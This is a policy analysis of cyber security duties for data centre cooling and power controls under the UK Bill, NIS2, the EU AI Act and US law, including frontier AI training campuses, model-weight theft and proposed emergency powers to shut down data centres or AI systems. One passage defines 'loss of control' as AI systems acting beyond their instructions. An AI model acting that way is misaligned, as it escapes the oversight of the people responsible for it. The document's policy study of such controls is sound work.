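The largest gap is the equipment already in plant rooms. The Cyber Resilience Act's design and update duties do not apply to products put on the market before 11 December 2027, unless they are substantially modified after that date. A controller sold in November 2027 could run until 2042 without the Act ever requiring its maker to update it. The duty to report exploited weaknesses does cover older products, so a maker may have to tell the authorities about a flaw that it has no duty to fix. Identical spare parts are also exempt, so operators can keep old machines running, but they can also replace a weak controller with an identical one.

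Operators must then protect the old equipment themselves, for example with a firewall. But they can do this only if they know the controller is there, and a contractor may have installed it years before any of these duties existed.

The duties also leave a gap around small maintenance firms. A refrigeration company with eight technicians may hold passwords for thirty plant rooms and still be too small to count as a managed service provider. In Britain, Ofcom could designate the company, but would first have to know about it. In the EU, the data centre operators would have to control it through their contracts, though a member state could decide to regulate it because of the risk.

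The third problem is that the duties are broad. Several fairly cheap measures would have helped in the invented case:

- keep the remote connection off until someone at the site approves a visit
- set limits inside the controller that a remote user can't change
- install a temperature alarm that doesn't depend on the building management system
- train staff to run the chillers by hand

The Commission's regulation comes close to requiring the first of these. It also requires temperature monitoring, but doesn't say that the alarm must be independent. The UK Bill mentions none of the four. Before an attack, an operator that had taken none of them could still argue that its measures were appropriate, and Ofcom would have no specific rule to cite in response. Ofcom would find that argument much easier to reject after a three-hour shutdown.

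### The case for outcome-based rules

The broad wording is deliberate. Narayan told MPs in February that Ofcom and other regulators would assess companies against their ultimate security duties. Codes of practice would describe ways to meet these duties, but "they will not be the only approaches", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2026).

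This approach suits plant rooms well. An old controller that doesn't support passwords could never meet a rule that every controller must have one. An outcome such as "only authorised people can change the cooling settings" lets the operator put the password on a gateway in front of the controller instead. Likewise, a ban on all remote connections would have stopped this intruder, but the operator would also have to wait for a technician to drive to the site during a heatwave.

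Specific rules also go out of date quickly. Parliament has already spent more than a year on the Bill, and a list of required technologies written in November 2025 might need changing before the duties began. A list can also encourage companies to do only what is on it.

Lord Clement-Jones suggested a compromise in August. A company that complied with a recognised standard would be presumed to have met the corresponding legal duty, unless a regulator showed otherwise. This would give operators some certainty without making any one method compulsory. However, the two standards he wanted ministers to include are a poor fit for a chiller. ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard for managing information security, lets companies choose which systems to certify, so his amendment would not extend the presumption to a controller that the company had left out. Cyber Essentials Plus, a British certification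 scheme, requires companies to install important security updates within 14 days, which is often unrealistic for equipment that cools a working data centre. IEC 62443, a set of international standards for industrial control systems, would suit the plant room much better.

Outcome-based rules can be specific. The EU's rule on remote maintenance requires approval and a time limit for each connection but lets the operator choose the technology. If the British code of practice included a similar outcome, Ofcom could assess operators against it. An inspector could check it in an afternoon by asking who is connected to the chillers and who approved their access.

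## Do these duties reach frontier AI campuses?

In Britain, the Bill would cover almost any site large enough to train a frontier AI model. In the EU, coverage depends on what the company running the site sells. In the United States, where most frontier capacity is located, an AI company could leave its chiller controls open to the internet without breaking any general federal rule.

A frontier AI campus is a site of one or more data centres, often with a capacity of hundreds of megawatts, where a company trains or runs the most capable models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and can use many thousands of chips for months. Inference is running a finished model to answer users' requests. The same chips can usually do both, so it is hard to classify a campus by its use.

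### Where the campuses are

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Colossus 2, near Memphis, as the largest operating site in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built it to train its Grok models. Its capacity is nearly half that of all Britain's data centres combined, and about 95 times the load at which the UK Bill starts to cover an enterprise site. Other American campuses are planned to be larger. Amazon has planned 2.2 gigawatts at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic trains models, and the campus that OpenAI uses at Abilene, Texas, had a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts in 2025.

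Britain plans data centres on this scale but has much less equipment. Its AI Growth Zones, where the government has promised faster planning decisions and grid connections, are meant for data centres of more than 500 megawatts. A single site of that size would increase Britain's data centre capacity by a quarter. In September 2025 the cloud company Nscale announced a smaller project, a 50-megawatt AI data centre for Microsoft at Loughton in Essex, with room to grow to 90 megawatts.

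In the EU, the developer Start Campus plans 1.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at Sines in Portugal. Nscale agreed in October 2025 to install about 12,600 Nvidia chips there for Microsoft. In May 2025, a consortium that includes the French AI company Mistral announced a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris and expected to open the first part in 2028.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found about 75% of the computing power in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. The paper estimates that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's total, so the shares are rough, but the American lead is too large for the missing data to reverse. The American rules, the least demanding of those compared here, therefore apply to most frontier capacity. Some new capacity will fall outside all these regimes, including the 1-gigawatt campus that OpenAI and its partners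 announced for Abu Dhabi in 2025.

### An AI company that trains on its own site

Suppose an AI company that sells nothing owns a 300-megawatt campus, runs the chillers with its own staff and uses every chip to train models it has not yet released.

In Britain this is an enterprise data centre, because the company owns it and uses it only for its own business. Its 300 megawatts is so far above the Bill's 10-megawatt threshold for such sites that the confusion over "rated IT load" makes no difference. The company would have to register with Ofcom, secure the controllers and report incidents.

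The same company would probably have no duties under NIS2, because nobody else keeps computers on the campus and the company therefore provides no data centre service to anyone. Recital 35 confirms that the directive does not cover in-house corporate data centres. Germany's extra test would not apply either, because it counts the power a colocation company has agreed by contract to supply, and this campus has no such contracts. A colocation company with 60 staff and one small hall would have to control remote access to its chillers, while the owner of a campus hundreds of times larger would not.

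The EU's legislators probably excluded in-house data centres because, at the time, these were usually a company's own server rooms, and regulating the owner's main business seemed enough. NIS2 did not list model training among the businesses it covered. The British government took a similar view in 2023, when its proposals left out enterprise sites, but it had changed its mind by the time it introduced the Bill in November 2025.

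The United States would impose no general security duty on the campus. Once the CIRCIA rule is in force, the company would probably have to report serious attacks. The proposed grid standards would also apply because of the site's size. Singapore's security licence is only for sites with outside customers, and Australia's data storage class covers only sites with a government or critical infrastructure customer. Britain is therefore the only one of the five jurisdictions where a law about data centres would require the owner of a pure training site to secure its cooling controls.

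### Does selling access to a model change the answer?

Most frontier AI companies train models and also sell access to them, either as a chatbot subscription or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. API customers pay by the amount of text processed.

In Britain, an enterprise data centre must have the "sole purpose" of providing IT services for its owner's undertaking. A campus that an AI company uses to serve paying customers could fail this test if serving them counts as a second purpose. But the campus could also be said to serve only the AI company's business, just as a bank's data centre serves the bank even though customers check their balances on it. The second reading seems stronger, but it makes no difference to a 300-megawatt campus, which is above both the general threshold of 1 megawatt and the enterprise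 threshold of 10 megawatts. The classification matters only for sites between those sizes, such as a 6-megawatt site that a developer uses to answer requests close to its London customers.

In the EU, selling API access could bring the company under these duties by making it a cloud computing provider, which NIS2 treats as a separate category from data centre service providers. The company still provides no data centre service, because API customers do not house equipment on the campus. The directive defines cloud computing as a digital service that gives on-demand access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", and its recitals include software among those resources. A model API fits this definition well, because customers sign up without speaking to anyone, use as much as they pay for, and share the same chips.

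An AI company could object that its customers buy answers rather than computing, because a chatbot user can only ask questions, whereas an ordinary cloud customer can decide what the rented machine does. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot but weak if the company also lets customers reserve capacity or train their own versions of a model on its chips.

If the company is a cloud provider, its duty extends beyond the machines that serve customers. Article 21 of NIS2 covers the systems that companies use "for their operations or for the provision of their services", and training the next model is part of an AI company's operations. So a campus that was outside the duty while its owner sold nothing could come under it once the owner opened an API, even if the API ran on different machines in another country. Recital 35 would not change this, because it excludes in-house sites from the definition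 of a data centre service but does not limit what a cloud provider must protect.

British law on cloud providers is narrower, because it covers only the systems a provider relies on to deliver its cloud service. A campus used only for training would fall outside that duty and come under the Bill as a data centre instead. It is also unclear whether British law treats a chatbot as a digital service. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment in August to add "an AI product or service" to the definition, explaining that she wanted to find out whether it already included large language models and chatbots.

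A developer that puts its campus in a subsidiary to avoid the EU duties might make that subsidiary a data centre provider, even if the subsidiary sells nothing to the public. The exclusion covers a data centre that an organisation owns and operates for its own purposes, and a subsidiary that houses its parent's servers is arguably serving somebody else.

### A cloud company with one customer

Much frontier training takes place on sites that a cloud company owns and equips with its own servers, largely for one AI developer, as at New Carlisle. This arrangement is the easiest for European and British regulators to cover, because the owner is selling computing to another company.

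The site would not serve solely the cloud company's own undertaking, so the UK Bill's 1-megawatt threshold would apply. The company already has a separate duty as a cloud provider under the NIS Regulations. If both duties covered the Loughton site, one failed cooling loop there could require a report to Ofcom about the building and another to the Information Commission about the cloud service.

In the EU, a cloud company would gain little by arguing that a site used entirely by one customer is not part of a "shareable" pool and so falls outside NIS2's definition of cloud computing. The directive's recitals recognise private clouds, which serve a single organisation, and if the service were not cloud computing, it would look very much like a data centre service to a third party. Large cloud companies are also covered because of their other customers, and must protect the systems they use for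 all their operations.

American law again imposes no general duty. Even if the cloud company also sells to federal agencies, a campus devoted to one AI developer can fall entirely outside the boundary of the company's government service. The developer's protection would then come from its contract. A customer that rents a whole campus has far more bargaining power than a colocation tenant with two racks, so it could demand an inventory of the controllers, the right to approve remote connections and the right to inspect the plant room, though none of the American rules requires it to do so.

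### A leased building whose tenant runs the cooling

Ownership is more complicated at Abilene. The developer Crusoe built the first buildings, a joint venture between Crusoe and investment firms owns them, and Oracle leased them to supply computing to OpenAI. Each company could reasonably think another was responsible for the passwords on the plant-room equipment.

A simpler case shows a possible gap in the law. A property company owns a 200-megawatt building and leases it to an AI company, whose staff run the chillers and use the servers only for training.

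Under the UK Bill, an enterprise data centre is one that a person "owns or manages" in connection with their own undertaking. The tenant manages the site, so it has duties, but the landlord would probably have none.

NIS2's exclusion for in-house data centres may not apply where a tenant operates a building it doesn't own. But to be covered, the tenant would still have to provide a data centre service, and it houses only its own machines. The landlord provides the building, but a data centre service must also include power distribution and environmental control, which the tenant runs. Even if installing the chillers brought the landlord within the definition, it would have to protect only the systems it uses itself, and it may not use any. It is therefore possible that nobody would have a duty to secure the cooling.

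The duties cover the Sines campus much better. Start Campus is a data centre provider if it supplies power and cooling to Nscale. Nscale is a cloud provider because it supplies computing to Microsoft, which is also a cloud provider. All three may have to manage risks to the systems they use, including risks that come from their suppliers.

For every arrangement in the table below, US law imposes no general duty to secure the plant, but it will probably impose a duty to report serious attacks once the CIRCIA rule is in force.

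| Campus of 200 MW or more | UK Bill, once in force | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI company trains on its own site and sells nothing | Covered, as an enterprise site above 10 MW | Not covered, because it provides no service to others |
| AI company trains on its own site and sells access to its models | Covered on either reading of "sole purpose" | Probably covered as a cloud provider, because training is part of its "operations" |
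| Cloud company owns the site and serves one AI company | Covered | Covered, as a cloud provider or a data centre provider |
| AI company leases the building, runs the cooling and sells nothing | Covered, because it "manages" the site | Probably nobody covered |

### A stopped training run and a stolen model

Ministers have justified the British duties by the harm that a data centre's failure does to other people. According to Westminster Brief, one told the Lords that the Bill would regulate data centres because they hold everything from patient records to financial systems. Another, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, defended the Bill's narrow scope by saying that it covers services whose failure "poses imminent threat to life". A campus that only trains models holds no patient records, and a two-day delay in finishing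 a model endangers nobody's life.

If an intruder stopped the chillers and halted a training run on 200,000 chips for three hours, the idle time would cost €1.2 million at €2 per chip per hour. The chips' work since the last checkpoint, a regularly saved copy of the model from which training can restart, would also be lost, and any damaged equipment would add to the cost. The British government's economic argument in 2023 was that an outage can cost the country far more than it costs the operator. Here, almost all of the loss would fall on the AI company, so it already has a good reason to protect its cooling.

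The argument for regulation is stronger when the same chips run models for the public. A hospital or a bank may have built the model into its work, and the AI company will not bear their losses if the model goes down. A well-prepared company can send requests to another site if that site has enough spare chips. A campus can also switch from training to inference within a day, so a company cannot sensibly secure the cooling for only one of these uses. That is the best reason for the Bill not to distinguish between them, though ministers did not rely on it.

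A state might also stop a rival's training run for strategic reasons. This would harm no customers, but a government that regarded AI as important to national security would care a great deal about it. The Bill's powers over national security threats suit that case better than its ordinary duties do.

The duties may not cover the theft of a model's weights, even though the thief gains the product of the whole training run and can use the model without the developer's safeguards. Copying the weights doesn't affect cooling or disrupt service to customers. Under the UK Bill, the essential service is providing a building with power, cooling and security, and the duty covers the systems that service relies on. A developer could argue that the building houses the servers holding the weights but does not rely on them. If so, the developer would have to report a serious cooling failure that harmed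 nobody, but perhaps not the theft of its most valuable model. Ofcom could answer that the service includes keeping the IT equipment secure. That reading is fair if the intruder came in through the data centre's own systems, but weaker if an employee copied the file.

EU law deals with theft more directly. Under the Commission's regulation, an incident is significant if it is capable of causing the exfiltration of trade secrets, such as unreleased model weights. It is also significant if it causes a direct financial loss above the lower of €500,000 and 5% of annual turnover. The halted training run might meet that test, depending on whether idle chips count as a direct loss. The regulation therefore handles both incidents reasonably well, but its definitions may exclude the affected company.

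In the United States, CIRCIA fits a training campus better than either European regime does, but it only requires operators to report incidents. It covers harm to the victim's own business as well as harm to customers, and the statute lists both a substantial loss of confidentiality and a disruption of business or industrial operations. An attack that halted training would probably be reportable, and so would a theft of model weights.

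Securing the plant room can also protect the model weights, because cooling contractors often have access to the owner's network. In 2013, thieves used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter the network of the American retailer Target and took details of about 40 million payment cards. The contractor used that login for billing and project management, not to control refrigeration, so better security on the cooling equipment would not have stopped the theft. Separating contractors' accounts from the systems that held card details might have prevented it.

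### What the frontier AI laws say about buildings

Several newer laws apply to the developers of powerful models wherever their chips are, so most questions about who owns the building don't arise. The laws' security provisions are mainly about theft.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering power and cooling systems at these campuses. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models, must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model". This duty has no megawatt threshold and no exception for in-house sites. It applies to models that a company offers in the EU, even if it trains them elsewhere. The Act may therefore cover the security of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, while NIS2 might not cover an identical campus in Bavaria.

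It is debatable whether "physical infrastructure" includes a chiller controller. A model cannot run without cooling, and someone who hacks the controller has carried out a cyber attack on the infrastructure. But the Act's recitals link the duty to leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggest measures such as securing weights and servers. A developer could argue that overheating in a data hall is unrelated to any of these.

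The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, supports the developer's position. Under its security measures, companies should protect unreleased model weights by tracking which devices hold them, limiting who can access them, guarding against insiders and restricting physical access to data centres. The code contains nothing on cooling controls or backup power. Companies can rely on it to show compliance, so in practice a signatory could meet its security commitments even if the controllers on its cooling pumps were insecure.

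The code requires developers to report serious incidents. These include serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must normally report within five days. An attack that stopped the chillers at a training site might count as a breach, but the code's examples of breaches concern model weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, but it lets them choose the measures. The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, and a halted training run does not count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to follow California's law closely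 but has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Neither state law sets requirements for a data centre's power or cooling controls.

These laws, which were never meant to keep data centres running, can give a developer strict duties about what its models might do and detailed duties about who can copy them. The developer may still have no clear duty to secure the equipment that cools the chips.

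### A power to shut data centres down

Most of the UK Bill is about keeping data centres running, but some parliamentarians also wanted it to include a power to switch them off. In *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, Sobel (2026) proposed letting ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that they run, in an emergency. Alex Sobel is a Labour MP, and his 11 co-sponsors included two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru MP and an independent, so support, though small, crossed party lines.

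An emergency would exist only if network and information systems were compromised, an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, and the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. The operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or award compensation.

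The clause would also have required operators of sites used to train or run AI to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure channel open to ministers, and hold regular drills. Many ordinary colocation sites would have qualified, because a single tenant running a chatbot would mean the site was used to run AI.

Campuses are designed to be hard to switch off. If someone opened the main breaker, the batteries and generators would take over within seconds. Stopping the pumps would shut the chips down in minutes but might damage some of them. A clean shutdown needs a control that halts the computing and then disconnects every power path, including the backups. An intruder who captured that control could do in one step what would otherwise take separate attacks on the breakers, batteries and generators. Sobel's clause required secure communication with ministers but set no security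 standard for the shutdown control. The Bill's general duty would presumably cover the control, since it would be a programmed device on which the service depends.

His wording would also have missed an emergency caused by a model still in training or used only internally by its developer, however dangerous the model was. It covered only emergencies caused by an AI system that a data centre had made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services.

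MPs did not vote on Sobel's clause. The MP Valerie Vaz (2026), in *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill: Remaining Stages*, listed three votes on amendments on 16 June, and none was on his clause.

Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron brought the idea back in the Lords in August. Their version covered AI systems "operating from data centres" as well as widely deployed ones, which closed the gap for models in training. It put duties on AI companies as well as data centre operators, and set a maximum sentence of two years in prison for failing to prepare for a shutdown. Baroness Kidron separately proposed that companies should need approval from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, before offering certain AI products in Britain.

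Supporters of a shutdown power can point to incidents that the government itself takes seriously. Critics object that a British minister could close a data hall in Essex, but a copy of the same model would keep running in Indiana. In *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026), the response to the peers' proposal was that Britain must also reduce its reliance on foreign technology. MPs had already rejected a clause requiring a strategy for that, by 255 votes to 77.

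Ministers refused the shutdown power in September 2026, but *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The Bill's national security directions might also provide part of the shutdown power, since a minister might direct an operator to turn off a data hall. But such an order is much less useful if nobody has installed the controls or practised the procedure.

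### The government's own AI clause

The government had resisted singling out AI for most of the Bill's passage. When an MP proposed in February that companies should report failures involving AI, the minister replied that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming one source of risk would give it undue priority, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. The MP withdrew the amendment. The minister's position makes sense for a plant room, because an operator needs to know about an unauthorised change to a set point whether a person or an AI agent made it.

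By October the government had changed its position. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs on 12 October that it was considering how the Bill could better protect against AI cyber attacks and "loss of control", meaning AI systems acting beyond their instructions. He gave near-miss reporting as an example. A week later the government tabled its clause, whose stated purpose was to find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper reported that regulations and consultation with industry would follow.

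Critics of the Bill thought it would grant much broader powers. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, ministers would get broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their models, and punish those that refused. These powers would come from the Bill's rules on critical suppliers. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a supplier and be subject to those rules.

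Google has used AI to control cooling in some of its own data centres since 2018. A developer that supplied such a system to a British colocation company could have duties covering the model that adjusts the chillers, but none covering the chillers at the campus where it trained that model. A foreign developer's campus would come under scrutiny only to the extent that it affected the service supplied in Britain.

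Smith's complaint about scrutiny is strong. The government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, and she expected 26 October to be the only real opportunity to examine it. Her economic argument is that Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own, so it should not discourage foreign ones. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Those figures are weaker evidence against the clause than they appear, because Britain had no law specifically for frontier AI, so other rules or commercial decisions must explain its 7%.

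Parliament was still considering the Bill on 5 December, so the clause was not yet law. Even if it becomes law, its effect on AI companies will depend on the later regulations.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has pressed for something broader. In October it took evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, then from the companies themselves, and said it would assess the Bill's new protections against that evidence (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). Its chair, Liam Byrne, said companies must not be free to "unleash dangers they cannot control".

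The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November and identified ten gaps in Britain's approach. One is the lack of a "power to stop", which suggests that the committee did not think the government's October clause met the need behind Sobel's amendment. (Chris Bloore, one of Sobel's co-sponsors, sits on the committee.) Another concerns controls on training, internal use and "enforceable containment". New rules on those subjects would apply to a campus before its model had any customers, which is the stage that laws about continuity of service fit worst.

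None of the ten headings is about the security of the buildings, their power or their cooling. The government normally has two months to respond to a committee report, so its reply is due in January 2027.

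## Is there evidence that such duties improve security?

There is fair evidence that legal duties make companies spend more on cyber security and change their procedures. The evidence that they prevent attacks or outages is much weaker. Neither the British government's reviews nor ENISA's surveys isolate the effect of a law on the computers that control power and cooling in data centres. The closest evidence comes from other industries, and much of it is companies' own accounts of their improvement.

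### What British operators changed after 2018

Energy, water, transport and health organisations in Britain have had duties under the NIS Regulations since 2018. For the UK government's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, published in 2022, officials invited all 605 regulated organisations to answer an online survey, but only 82 did. They included 68 of the 436 operators of essential services, down from 117 respondents of that kind in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Post-Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2020). None of the 82 was regulated as a data centre operator.

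Of the 68 operators, 79% said the Regulations had led them to introduce or strengthen policies for managing security risk. Board support for cyber security had grown at 71% of them, and 62% had updated their procedures for handling incidents. Regulators had also given more than 60 operators improvement plans, which could include replacing outdated systems. The plans are stronger evidence than the survey answers because someone outside the company identified the weaknesses, although a plan doesn't prove that anyone fixed them.

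Companies that take security seriously are probably more likely to answer a voluntary survey about it. Most of the operators (85%) had already been improving their security before the law took effect. The regulators thought the Regulations had sped up changes that companies would have made anyway.

The government compared these operators with British businesses in general, of which only 33% had a formal cyber security policy in 2021. It took the difference as a sign that the Regulations worked. But 65 of the 68 operators were large organisations, while most British businesses are small. A comparison with large companies outside the regime, such as supermarkets, would have been fairer.

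Incident figures are also inconclusive, and the government concluded that it could not tell whether the Regulations had reduced the number of incidents. Organisations reported 13 incidents in 2019 and 12 in 2020, when the government had expected at least 39 a year, but seven of the nine regulators thought the reporting threshold was too high. Nobody had counted incidents before the Regulations began, and a fall might only mean that companies were detecting fewer of them. The government also ruled out a comparison with other countries, because their laws and definitions of an incident differ.

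The Regulatory Policy Committee (2022), which checks the quality of such reviews, rated this one fit for purpose, meaning that it judged the evidence good enough to support the recommendation to keep and amend the Regulations.

Only two regulators confirmed that they had used their enforcement powers, and no organisation had received a penalty. About half of the operators said the enforcement regime had not led them to improve anything. This part of the review is now out of date for energy, because Stuart Okin of Ofgem told MPs in February 2026 that the regulator had used all its enforcement powers over seven years, "including penalties" (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witnesses*, 2026). The 2022 survey therefore tested the duties mostly without fines, and energy companies might answer differently today.

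### How much of the cost was paperwork?

The Regulations cost far more than the government had forecast, mainly because companies spent more on security. These are average yearly costs across all the regulated organisations, in 2016 prices:

| Cost | Forecast in 2018 | Estimate in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra security spending | £40.6 million | £101.1 million |
| Showing regulators that they comply | £0.2 million | £1.2 million |
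| Running the regulators | £4.1 million | £4.4 million |
| Reporting incidents | £73,000 | £1,000 |

The 2022 figure for security spending is a rough estimate. It is based on spending bands chosen by a few dozen operators and on the assumption that they will keep spending on physical security every year.

Even so, the table is evidence against the claim that such rules mostly produce paperwork. Operators spent about 1% as much on showing compliance as on the extra security. The true share is probably higher, since some of the staff and consultants in the first row must also have written reports. One organisation put its compliance cost at £1 million, for more than 2,000 hours of work by technical staff and managers. Others complained about the time they spent "unpicking" the Cyber Assessment Framework. But 84% of the operators used the framework, and nearly all who rated it found it at least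 moderately useful.

### What ENISA has found under NIS2

The European surveys are larger. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) draws on answers from 1,080 professionals, mostly at large organisations. Legal compliance was a main reason for security spending at 70% of the organisations. Asked what the spending had achieved, 45% named better compliance, 41% said they identified and reduced risks better, and 35% said they detected incidents faster. At most 21% reported a clearer view of their IT and operational technology (OT). ENISA's conclusion that the benefits go beyond compliance is reasonable, but the people judging the results may also have been responsible for the spending.

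Patching speed is a more concrete measure, and the survey shows no sign of improvement. About 60% of organisations took more than a month to patch critical weaknesses in important systems, compared with 56% in ENISA's 2022 survey. The newer sample includes sectors that NIS2 had only just added, so NIS2 may not have caused the increase. Organisations most often named old systems and the limits of OT as their main obstacle to meeting NIS2's requirements (27%). Patching speed is also a poor guide to the security of a plant room, because delaying a patch there may be the right decision.

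*ENISA NIS360* (Skritaite, Philippou and Komzaite-Kraujale, 2026) is more relevant because it rates each sector's cyber security maturity. It puts data centres at the upper end of "moderate", with no significant change from earlier assessments. All the digital infrastructure companies in the survey had basic security measures, but about half of the cloud and data centre providers said they recorded risks without systematically prioritising or treating them.

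That finding is the strongest support for the criticism that these duties produce paperwork rather than security. Such a provider could correctly document the chiller manufacturer's permanent remote connection as a risk and still leave it open for years.

Most telecoms companies, which have had security duties for longer, do prioritise and treat the risks they record. Data centres may catch up as their regulators gain experience. But telecoms companies differ from data centres in many other ways, and ENISA's scores can't separate those differences from the effect of the law. ENISA also counts legislation and supervision towards a sector's maturity, so a sector with better laws can score higher even if its equipment is no safer.

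ENISA also found a reason to distrust companies' self-reports. Cloud, data centre and core internet companies said they regularly tested their incident response plans, but their supervisors said they did not get that impression from their supervisory work.

NIS2 has had little time to work because many member states were late to apply it. ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* (2024) surveyed 1,350 organisations before most of the new duties took effect, giving the agency a baseline for later comparisons that the British government lacked. But neither that survey nor the later ones give separate results for the security of data centre cooling controls, so comparing them would not show whether those controls had become more secure.

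### Operational technology under mandatory standards

Evidence from power companies is more relevant to data centre plant rooms than evidence from most regulated businesses, because power companies run a great deal of operational technology (OT). Skritaite and colleagues rate electricity as the most mature part of the energy sector, ahead of gas and oil, and attribute this partly to its additional cyber security rules. But the ratings could have other explanations. For example, electricity and gas businesses often belong to the same utility groups, while oil companies have tended to work alone. Even in this relatively well-regulated sector, many companies have a limited view of their OT and cannot always install patches on time.

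The North American grid standards are a stricter test because their requirements are detailed and auditors check compliance. In 2019, more than ten years after the first cyber security standards became mandatory, NERC settled a case with a power company over 127 violations for $10 million. The settlement shows that mandatory standards can expose weaknesses and lead to financial penalties, but also that a company can still break them on a large scale after being bound by them for years. The number of violations isn't evidence of how secure the company would have been without the standards.

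A data centre might also respond differently from a power company, which employs engineers who understand its control equipment. Data centre operators often leave their chillers to a contractor. A new duty could help a data centre more, because it has more left to fix, or less, if the contractor never hears about the duty.

### How many attacks would the UK Bill have to prevent?

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put an impact assessment for the Bill before the UK Parliament in November 2025. The department estimated that regulating data centres would cost £149 million over the ten years to 2035. This is a present value, which counts later costs for slightly less than earlier ones, and is equivalent to a steady cost of about £18 million a year.

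The department put no money value on the benefits. It said it could not estimate how many attacks the Bill would prevent, and cited the lack of evidence in the 2022 review. Instead, it used a break-even test, which divides the yearly cost of the rules by the cost of one attack to show how many attacks the rules must prevent each year to cover their cost.

The department used estimates by the consultancy KPMG for the cost of an attack. In the information sector, which the department considered the closest match for data centres, the average cost to a large company was about £1.1 million. Dividing £18 million by £1.1 million gives about 16 attacks a year.

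The answer depends heavily on both numbers:

| Assumption | Yearly cost of the rules | Cost of one attack | Attacks to prevent each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department's estimates | £18 million | £1.1 million | 16 |
| Costs exceed the forecast as much as they did after 2018 | £43 million | £1.1 million | 39 |
| Each attack also costs customers £10 million | £18 million | £11.1 million | Fewer than 2 |

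The second row is based on the cost record of the existing Regulations. The government forecast a net cost to business of £20.4 million a year and later estimated it at £49.2 million in the same prices, about 2.4 times as much. The £10 million in the third row is invented.

Preventing 16 costly attacks a year on data centres would be a lot, given that all the organisations under the NIS Regulations together reported 22 incidents in 2021, though the high threshold for reporting kept that number down. The duties would therefore be hard to justify if only the operators' own losses counted.

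But the KPMG figure mostly leaves out the harm that an outage does to other people, which is the government's main reason for regulating data centres. The department acknowledged that the benefit of each prevented attack would be larger if it included cancelled hospital appointments or lost power and water. If one serious attack on a data centre typically costs its customers millions of pounds, as in the third row, the duties could pay for themselves by preventing one or two a year. The economic case depends on that cost, which the department did not estimate for data centres.

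The test also does not count measures that shorten an outage without preventing it. This is a serious omission for cooling controls, because training staff to run the chillers by hand might cut a three-hour shutdown to ten minutes.

Other parts of the assessment are weaker. It illustrates what the data centre measure could achieve with the 2022 failure at Guy's and St Thomas', which was not an attack. It also attributes the growth in board support at 71% of operators to NIS2, but that figure comes from the 2022 survey of British companies, which had duties under the older Regulations and answered before NIS2 became law.

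### Can Ofcom find the people?

If about half of providers record risks without acting on them, the effect of these duties on security depends heavily on whether anyone checks compliance. Ofcom starts with few resources for this. In the 2022 review, it put the cost of its work under the NIS Regulations at about £91,000 a year, which would pay for one or two people, while the energy regulators spent £1.4 million.

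Natalie Black, responsible for infrastructure at Ofcom, told MPs on 3 February 2026 that data centres would be "quite a substantial increase in responsibilities". She expected to add tens of staff but would not give a number until ministers had written the detailed regulations. The new staff would join the team that already supervises the security of telecoms networks. About 60% of that team came from the private sector. She argued that quality mattered more than the number of staff, and said Ofcom was looking at recruiting from universities accredited by the National Cyber Security Centre.

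Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, asked whether Ofcom could manage the work alongside its large new role in online safety. Black replied that the overlap helped because many of the companies and issues were the same. This is a fair answer for cloud companies but less convincing for cooling systems.

Ian Hulme of the Information Commissioner's Office warned that regulators and the companies they supervise were "all fishing in the same pond for skills". His team had about 15 people and expected to double. The shortage is likely to be worse for people who understand industrial controllers. In the survey by Philippou and colleagues, a third of organisations listed operational technology (OT) security among the skills they most needed, so Ofcom will have to compete with the companies it inspects for people with those skills.

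Ofgem is an example of a regulator with this expertise. According to Okin, it has 43 people working on cyber regulation and can call on a separate engineering team. It has written a 335-page guide to applying the Cyber Assessment Framework to operational technology in the energy industry, and has added requirements on physical security. Ofcom could save a good deal of time by adapting that guide, which would be easier than hiring as many engineers as Ofgem has.

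### Paperwork against voluntary practice
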